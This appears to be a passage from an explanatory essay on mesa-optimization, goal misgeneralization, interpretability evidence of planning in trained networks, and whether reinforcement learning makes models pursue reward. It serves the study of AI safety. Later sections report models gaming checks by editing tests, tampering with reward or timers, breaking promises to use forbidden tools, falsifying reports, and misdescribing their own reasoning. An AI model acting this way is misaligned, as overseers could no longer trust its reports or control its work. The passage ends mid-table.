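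The 2019 paper notes in a footnote that it assumes search is enough to produce coherent objectives, though it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Joar Skalse, one of the paper's co-authors, gives reasons to doubt both in *Two senses of "optimizer"*. A program that solves the bakery's problem runs an optimization algorithm, but it has no tendency to fill the world with bread. Conversely, a simple learning agent that looks up its actions in a table can reliably steer its surroundings without running any such algorithm (unless finding the highest number in the table counts as one). One commenter replied that training can change a program from outside, so a model that only solves problems early in training may become one that steers the world later.

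In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett challenges the idea of a fixed objective with an imaginary lunar lander. The lander trained only on red landing pads and follows a list of rules, such as firing one thruster slightly harder if the red ground is to the left. Given a blue pad and a red crater, it flies competently to the crater. Hubinger replied that more capable agents of this type would still be optimizing, with an objective that depends on the situation. Barnett objected that if an objective is full of special cases, we might as well list the rules. Hubinger thought a fixed list would be easy enough to read, and worried more about objectives that change through the agent's own search, as people's seem to.

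Whether a network has a separable objective affects what safety researchers should look for. If it does, they might be able to find the objective and check it before anyone uses the network. If it doesn't, a tool designed to find one could fail or give misleading results.

Humans are the standard example of mesa-optimizers, but in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* Barnett argues that we don't fit the definition. When people make a decision, they usually consider three or four options at most, so habit has already narrowed the choice. Barnett also doubts that anyone could extract a consistent objective from a human brain. Others answered that people do sometimes search explicitly, such as when they try to get out of debt.

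One commenter compared three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans to escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning an escape. Five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time will hold Carol with 99.999 percent certainty, because all five would have to fail by coincidence. Bob will look for a way to make them fail together, so a prison architect should worry about him almost as much as about Alice. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks partial optimizers are harmless. But the comparison makes mesa-optimization something a system does only some of the time, so we can no longer predict the rest of its behaviour from the objective it uses in that hour.

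### Wrong goals without search

A model can also competently pursue the wrong goal without doing any search that we know of. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on simple video games. In CoinRun, the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent generally ignored it and still ran skilfully to the end.

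In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

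Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization. Observers could see that the networks were going to the wrong place without finding a search procedure inside them. Barnett had suggested that a network could collect keys by following a wall until a key came into view and then moving towards it. The experiments don't rule out search, but their results can be explained without it.

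They also cast doubt on the assumption of a single objective. The CoinRun agent had an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The actor seemed to have learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, although the training reward had been for the coin.

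The agent went for the coin much more often when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not always be enough. If a mouse's cheese is in the corner of 99.5 percent of mazes, a policy of always going to the corner scores within half a percent of the best possible. Training that stops within 1 percent of the best could produce that policy. The researchers propose training with an adversary that chooses mazes where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have earned, such as mazes with the cheese elsewhere if the mouse always goes to the corner.

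An ideal version of this method provably prevents the failure, and in experiments existing versions reduced it without eliminating it. But the method needs a correct reward in the unusual mazes, so somebody must already know what the agent ought to do there.

### Wider definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its subject without mentioning search. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it could easily do what its designers intended but behaves consistently with some other goal instead. It doesn't need to represent that goal internally or want to pursue it. In one example, a language model saw ten sums, each with two unknown values to ask about. Given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. This counts as a goal by their definition, but "habit" would describe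 it just as well.

Barnett prefers to speak of malign generalization, which means that a system does something so bad in use that we would rather it had failed completely. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and used "objective robustness" for the wider problem. Other writers have stretched the narrow term instead. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies "inner misalignment" to any difference between a trained function and the best possible one. The same agent can therefore pass by one definition and fail by another:

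| Failure | What the model must contain | Does the key-collecting agent count? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner misalignment, for Hubinger and colleagues | A search procedure and an explicit objective | Only if it searches |
| Goal misgeneralization, for Shah and colleagues | Nothing in particular | Yes |
| Malign generalization, for Barnett | Nothing in particular | Only if we would prefer it to do nothing |
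| Inner misalignment, in *Take Goodhart Seriously* | Nothing in particular | Yes, and so would an agent that walked into walls |

A co-author of the 2019 paper, replying to Barnett, was happy to give up the claim that agents are optimizers but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward it trained on. That seems the best part to keep, since it doesn't depend on any theory of search. It still assumes that the agent has goals, and the question "What's 6?" is weak evidence that it does.

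### Whose intentions?

The standard for outer alignment is the programmers' intentions. Suppose the programmers of a navigation app want to save its users time and write a reward that measures this correctly. Training then produces a model that searches for routes by the same measure. Outer and inner alignment have both succeeded, but the app still fills the streets of Leonia with cars. The residents can't describe their complaint as a mismatch between any two of these objectives, because they object to the intention itself.

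The wider definitions keep this standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues judge an agent by "the designer's intended goal". Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. They call this goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". That condition depends on the designers' intentions, not on anything in the agent or the maze. If the designers had cared about colour, the same behaviour would have been a success.

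Starting with the designers is defensible, because if developers can't get a model to pursue a goal they have chosen, they can't get it to respect Leonia's residents either. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* defines "aimability" as making a system do what its creator, owner or user intends, "whether or not that thing is good or bad", and "goalcraft" as choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Inner and outer alignment, as the 2019 paper defines them, both belong to aimability, so spyware could be perfectly aligned in both respects.

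Hubinger's later *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that "we would judge to be bad". The definition doesn't specify who "we" are, so "we" could include people who had no part in building the system. A commuter who saves ten minutes and a resident who can't get out of the driveway would judge the same route differently.

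## Evidence of search inside trained networks

The experiment with chests and keys recorded where the agent went but not how the network chose its moves. Researchers have since looked inside several other networks for signs of search. Good evidence would show that a network represents several options, scores them, and picks one by its score. It would also show that the network's behaviour depends on this process, by altering an option or its score and finding that the behaviour changes as the researchers predicted.

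That last requirement matters because networks can contain information they don't use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect it in a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far in advance, although counting takes no planning.

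### Direct and amortized optimization

A network can also give very good answers without searching. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, distinguishes two ways of getting an answer. Direct optimization works out the best answer to each problem when the problem comes up. Amortized optimization learns from past solutions how to go straight from a problem to an answer. If $U(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to problem $x$, then

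$$\text{direct: } y = \arg\max_{y'} U(x, y') \qquad \text{amortized: } y = f_\phi(x)$$

where training has already set the parameters $\phi$ so that $f_\phi$ reproduces good answers to earlier problems. Training is expensive, but each answer afterwards is cheap.

Suppose the bakery recalculates its best plan every morning, while an apprentice has only seen the plans for a thousand past days. As long as a batch of cake earns about 30 euros, both will bake two batches of bread and three of cake. If cake goes up to 50 euros, the bakery will switch to four batches of cake and earn 200 euros. The apprentice, who has never seen such a price, may stick with the usual plan and earn 190.

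Many systems combine the two methods. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses a network's quick predictions to choose which moves to search. Millidge thinks the difference matters for safety because a direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things very different from anything it has done before, while an amortized one depends on how well it generalizes from its training. On this account, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that arises inside a network trained by amortized optimization. Millidge suspects that a powerful mesa-optimizer would be hard to fit into a network that runs a fixed number of steps without loops, but is uncertain about this.

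### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, combines a neural network with an ordinary program that searches through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network takes in a position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives every legal move a probability. Even so, it achieved a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

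The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

To test this, they used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle but replaced the activations at one square and one layer with those from a slightly different position, in which the winning move worked less well. Patching the square of White's second move had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the odds of the right first move, on average, by as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Excluding squares with an obvious role, patching the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

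They also found a single connection, out of about 1.5 million, that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 percent. A probe could predict White's second move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

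This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but a player can look ahead along one line of play without comparing it to others. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for such comparisons and did not test for them. Cruz (2025) tested for them in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two different first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. These results suggest that the network weighs alternatives, though Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

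Even if the network does search, its final move doesn't always match the search's result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move and the final output was wrong. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safe play, and 87 percent of the solutions involved giving up a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

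The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates who will win. In 97 percent of these puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. So the network contains something like an objective, in a component its designers built for it, but it can choose moves that go against that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, predicts that such a model's behaviour will be evidence of its objective. In these puzzles, an observer who inferred the network's objective from its moves would overestimate how much weight it gives to safety.

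### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a type of network to play the game, without giving it a model of the game or a planning algorithm. In 2019 they found that it played well and solved more levels when it had extra computing time before its first move.

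In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They trained probes to read off, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would leave it. Together, these predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

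They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. By altering the activations for a few squares, they marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. Alterations at the last layer made the agent take the long route itself in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box along it in 80.6 percent. Random alterations of the same size succeeded 27.8 and 4.1 percent of the time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a better one.

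In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found plans that predicted a similar agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave its network more time to compute before the agent made an irreversible move.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the plans form. The network keeps several grids of numbers, each standing for one direction of movement. A high number in the "right" grid means a box on that square will go right. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a square or so at a time. If a route hits a wall, a negative number appears there and spreads back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can form. When two routes lead away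 from the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

To check this, the researchers erased what the route grids had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other grids reduced it by 10.5 percent. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one, but both stayed active after the researchers cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other.

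Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a real mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and that its learned values differ from its training reward. The reward deducted 0.1 for every step, so a 10-step route earned 0.4 less than a 6-step route. Yet the numbers in the grids don't get lower as a route gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner, and so starts suppressing the longer one earlier. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

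This is the best case so far for calling a network a mesa-optimizer, since it has candidate routes and ways to compare them and choose one. It is less clear that it has an explicitly represented objective. The same numbers represent a route and determine how strongly it competes, and the preference for short routes is a side effect of how routes grow. Taufeeque and colleagues first write that the numbers "bear similarities" to a value function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation, but in their conclusion they treat the numbers as a value function. The cautious wording seems more accurate. Someone who wanted the agent to prefer long routes would have to change how the planning works, because they would not find a preference to edit.

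### Do language models plan their rhymes?

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, but it might already represent a word it will write later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an imitation of parts of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognizable concept. They used this imitation to form hypotheses, which they tested by altering the original model.

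In the main example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The model then compared someone's hunger to a starving rabbit. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme, including "like". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it described the path of a lone white rabbit.

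The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. For the others, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their method had missed the plans. They say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose the published examples from these successes.

Studies of other models in 2026 have had mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues reported evidence of planning in 23 openly available models and saw parallels with the findings for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both caused that word and shaped the text leading up to it. For example, a model that plans to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant"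 should first write "an". The largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Weakening the features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped mid-sized models that had got it wrong.

Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to it did not make it easier to reach. The models usually wrote most of the second line with little preparation, then used the end of the first line to find a rhyming sound when the second line was nearly finished.

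Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with interventions in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break of a couplet. They then replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the new rhyme, up to 63 percent of the time. The other two, including a Llama model more than twice its size, hardly reacted because they still relied on the last word of the first line. Judging by the probes alone, all three models would have seemed to plan at the line break.

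These results suggest that planning in language models is patchy. Hanna and Ameisen think pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan, because the training text always supplies the correct next word, even after the model has made a bad prediction. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may reward planning more. The models studied are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't infer from them how much the strongest models plan.

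Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence doesn't show the kind of search the 2019 definition describes. It shows that the model represents candidate words and that these affect what it writes, but not that it scores "rabbit" against "habit". The model may have learned from many poems that certain words tend to follow "grab it", which would be amortized optimization.

### Gradient descent in the prompt

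Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" for something quite different. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to run gradient descent on the data in its prompt. Suppose a prompt consists of numbers $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each of which is some unknown multiple $\Phi$ of the one before. The network could estimate $\Phi$ by minimizing its error on the numbers so far:

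$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} (\Phi e_i - e_{i+1})^2$$

If the prompt is 2, 6, this loss is $(2\Phi - 6)^2$, the same as in the earlier example of gradient descent. After two steps the estimate is again 2.88, so the network would predict about 17.3 for the next number, close to the correct 18. But here $\Phi$ exists only in the activations while the network reads this prompt, not in its parameters, and the network starts a new estimate for the next prompt.

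Von Oswald and colleagues showed mathematically that a simplified transformer can do this kind of calculation. A trained network that does it would have an objective (the prediction error) and a procedure that lowers that error step by step, so the term "mesa-optimizer" would apply fairly literally.

But this objective is only to fit the numbers in a prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues object that such a network isn't behaving like an agent. It resembles the program that solves the bakery's problem in this respect. A network could learn to do gradient descent on number sequences and still have no goals of the kind that worry alignment researchers.

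It is also uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary language models. Jenner and colleagues point out that studies of this kind use models trained for research on simple problems that one simple algorithm can solve. Predicting the next word of a novel is harder, because no single multiple connects each word to the next. Good predictions also don't show that a network uses gradient descent. It could find the multiple by dividing 6 by 2 or, with more data, by using the standard formula for the best-fitting $\Phi$, which requires no gradient steps. To tell these methods apart, researchers have to look at the network's intermediate calculations, as they did with the Sokoban agent.

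### Changing the plan or changing the objective

The studies support different parts of the definition:

| Study | Options found in the network | Evidence that it compares them | Objective separate from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Future moves, sometimes in two lines of play | Indirect, from puzzles with two good moves | The value head, but the chosen move can go against it |
| Sokoban | Routes for the boxes | Strong, since routes suppress each other | Not clearly, since the same numbers hold the routes and their strength |
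| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Words that could end the line | None | None |
| Gradient descent in the prompt | Successive estimates of a rule | Each step lowers the prediction error | The prediction error, if the hypothesis is right |

Most of the interventions changed a network's plan without changing any objective it might have. For example, Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent take a longer route, and it still solved the level.

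To show that an objective is separable, researchers would have to change it and see the same search procedure work toward the new one. For instance, they might get the Sokoban agent to plan routes that keep boxes away from targets, without retraining it. Moving a target to a different square would not be enough, because that changes the puzzle but not the objective. Flint's robot passes such a test, since a tiny change to its memory makes it carry the ball uphill. None of the chess, Sokoban or rhyme studies shows a network passing one.

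Safety researchers can sometimes use these methods to read what a small network is about to do, and even to change it, but they can't yet find a statement of the network's goal and check whether they approve of it. The Sokoban agent may not contain such a statement.

### Search in written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may propose a plan, find a problem with it and try another. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its plans to how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself in writing. Millidge says that prompting a model to reason this way brings out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

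An agent with tools can search explicitly. Suppose it has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. It writes three possible repairs to a file, runs the tests on each, and keeps the repair that passes the most. Anyone can read the options, the test results that rank them, and the choice, so identifying this as search doesn't require a probe.

The model is less obviously a mesa-optimizer, because the definition requires a search inside the system and an objective represented within it. The tests and part of the search are outside the system if it is the network alone, but inside if it also includes the text and the tools. In the second case, the objective is easy to separate from the search, since someone could replace the tests and the agent would look for a repair that passes the new ones. But this is the objective of the task, and it doesn't establish that the model has an objective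 of its own that it would bring to other tasks. The agent fits Wentworth's idea of general-purpose search, a procedure that accepts a wide range of goals, better than the picture of a network with one fixed goal.

Direct search can also become amortized. Leela's developers train its network to match the moves that the engine's search program selected, so the network learns to predict in one pass what the search would have found. Sandmann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning similarly trains reasoning models on the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. A model that once had to compare three repairs may learn to write the right one immediately. An observer would then see less search in the text, even though the model had become more capable.

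A habit learned from search can perform worse than the search itself. When Sandmann and colleagues turned Leela's search back on and gave it enough time, the engine solved the puzzles that the network alone had got wrong. Reasoning models might likewise correct a bad first guess if given enough room to reason, though they may not always do so.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one path inside the network estimated the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation played no part in producing the answer. Reasoning that a model writes beforehand can affect the answer, but it may still leave things out. Millidge raises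 the possibility that a model could also hide information for its own later use in text that looks ordinary.

Researchers can therefore apply the same standard to text as to activations. If an agent writes that its second plan is too expensive and then picks the third, they can lower the price and let the agent continue. If it now picks the second plan, the written comparison was probably part of how it chose. If it picks the third plan regardless of the price, something else determined the choice.

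## Whether models pursue the reward they were trained on

People often assume that reinforcement learning produces models that try to maximize reward, and textbooks describe the agent's job that way. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward "is not the optimization target". Readers still disagree about this claim, partly because they mean different things by "target". Researchers have recently tested whether reward matters to a model's choices, much as lowering the price of a plan shows whether the price mattered to an agent's choice.

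### What reward does in the formula

Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, the family of training algorithms that includes most reinforcement learning of language models. They adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = E\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward for the whole attempt. The gradient of the logarithm gives the direction that makes an action more likely, and the reward determines how far to move.

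Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter $\theta$ and puts rubbish in the bin with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it does so half the time, and the slope of the logarithm of this probability is 0.5. With a step size of 1, if the robot bins some rubbish and gets a reward of 1, $\theta$ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62 percent. A reward of 2 would raise the probability to 73 percent, and a reward of 0 would change nothing. After the reward of 1, the robot bins rubbish more often, but nothing in it refers to reward. If its owner stops both the rewards and the training, it will still bin rubbish 62 percent of the time.

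So the mathematics doesn't make reward the trained model's goal. Turner adds that a reward function needn't describe how good each outcome is. An owner might reward the robot for moving towards rubbish, even though the movement is useless in itself, because the reward helps the robot learn to pick the rubbish up.

Turner also predicted, though the formula doesn't imply it, that trained models won't come to value reward above everything else. Suppose the owner gives rewards by pressing a button, and the robot works out what the button does. Training has strengthened the robot's decisions about rubbish, not about buttons. If it pressed the button repeatedly, the updates would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. A robot that cared about rubbish and could foresee this would leave the button alone.

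Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward eventually, if the agent keeps trying every action and other assumptions hold. Turner remarks that if such proofs applied to people, we would all end up crossing the world to take cocaine.

### Selecting for reward

Turner argues that selecting models for getting high reward need not favour models that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as finishing the task. Similarly, evolution selected for fitness but didn't produce people who pursue fitness.

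But finishing the task and getting the reward don't always go together. Suppose a grader agrees with users on 95 out of 100 programming tasks, and on the other five rewards tidy code that doesn't work. A model that does what users want scores 95, while one that anticipates the grader scores 100, so training favours the second. One critic of Turner's essay thought this was a strong reason to expect any model that understands its situation well to seek reward. It is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but a model could also score 100 by learning a separate habit for each of the five tasks. Also, training can only strengthen a way of thinking that the model sometimes uses.

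Another objection is that a system that plans, such as a game engine searching for the moves with the highest predicted score, is aiming at its reward fairly literally. Turner had restricted the essay to training methods that don't plan, but another critic pointed out that these methods can produce a network that adapts its behaviour to reward.

In the critic's example, the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if the payoffs swap after training stops. A second network receives a record of its past rewards and is trained while the payoffs occasionally swap. If they swap again after its parameters are fixed, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then change to the other one, because it has learned to use reward as evidence about what to do next.

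That network could see its rewards, which the formula doesn't require. Whether reward can guide a model's choices therefore depends on what the model can observe or guess. A language model in training usually doesn't see its reward, but it may be able to guess fairly well what the grader checks.

Another reply to Turner is that reward is an optimization target for the researchers, whatever the model pursues, because they choose between training methods largely by how much reward the resulting systems earn, though they also care about cost and generality. This is true, and it helps explain why the usual way of talking seems natural. But it doesn't settle what the model pursues, just as knowing a breeder's aims doesn't tell us what a dog wants. A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers responded that the paper had already made Turner's main point, since a mesa-objective can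 differ from the reward.

### Gaming a task and valuing the signal

By 2025, language models were regularly passing tests without doing the work, and people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. In a reassessment that December, Turner answered that "reward hacking" had come to mean two different things. One is finding an unintended solution. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might instead list the correct output for each test, which doesn't show that it values reward. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself. A model that did this might overwrite the program that calculates its reward to make it always return the largest possible number.

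Turner thought nearly all the known cases were examples of unintended solutions. One experiment gradually led Anthropic's Claude towards editing its own reward function, but by Turner's count Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner accepts that this experiment tested only for tampering. A model could pursue reward without tampering, by choosing ordinary actions because it expected them to earn reward.

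The line between gaming a reward and tampering with it isn't always clear. One model, told to make a program run faster, changed the timer so that it reported zero. A reader of the reassessment thought this looked like tampering. Another replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, not part of it. Nobody disputed what the model had done, so whether it counts as tampering depends on where we draw the function's boundary.

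Turner did withdraw one argument from the 2022 essay. It held that reward could become a model's main goal only if the model started thinking about reward early in training, before it developed other goals, and that at this stage it would have no concept of reward. But a language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes thinks about what will earn reward, and this helps it score well, training can strengthen the habit. Turner also worries that models may learn from their training text that clever AI systems seek reward, and then behave the same way.

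Turner now considers such models more likely than in 2022 but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously. The prediction will fail if someone publishes a result in which a trained system meets these conditions:

- It chooses more reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without more reward, in more than 70 percent of cases and in varied settings.
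- Nobody told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Turner had said that nobody knew how to test reliably why a model took an action. This is hard because a model trying to please its grader and a model trying to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a way to tell the two apart. They change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

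Reward-seeking here means the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a test's scoring program or a monitor watching the model at work. The definition applies whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The simplest way to test whether a model seeks reward is to put the grader's preferences in the prompt, and this sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes asking a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models often recognize such conflicts as tests and do what they think the tester wants.

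Højmark and colleagues therefore used training to give models these beliefs. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts about, for example, comprehensions and loops, two equivalent ways of building a list in the programming language Python. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

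Then both copies wrote programs. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy uses feature $f$ when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent. The gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. (A model that already uses comprehensions almost all the time can't move much further, so for many comparisons the researchers use the logarithm of the odds instead of percentages.)

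The opposing party is essential. In early trials without one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and began using comprehensions. A model that learned only about the grader might likewise assume that users wanted what the grader wanted.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the party each version was trained to please, with a gap of 81 points for the grader-trained version when they set the grader against users. On three other kinds of task, the user-trained version leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that version's training, since the original model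 already favoured the grader. They may be right, but the exception makes the check less convincing.

### What changed during training

The main experiment used four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the grader gap grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. If later snapshots had just become better at learning from documents, those gaps should have grown too. The growth in the grader gap was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

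Preferences about loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with preferences about honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its work. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse.

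| Snapshot | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the leadership in that version wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

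The researchers also tested two models that the AI safety group Redwood Research had trained to cheat at programming tasks by editing the tests. The average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that Kimi had absorbed its training less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

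This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. But it comes from one production run, mostly on short tasks, and it doesn't show how o3 behaved after safety training. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. If we found no gap in a new model, we couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted the beliefs.

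### Why both claims can stand

Højmark and colleagues cite Turner's essay in support of their own definition, because a model can score well without having any concept of reward. The two sides agree about that and measure different things:

| | Turner's "reward optimizer" | Reward-seeking, for Højmark and colleagues |
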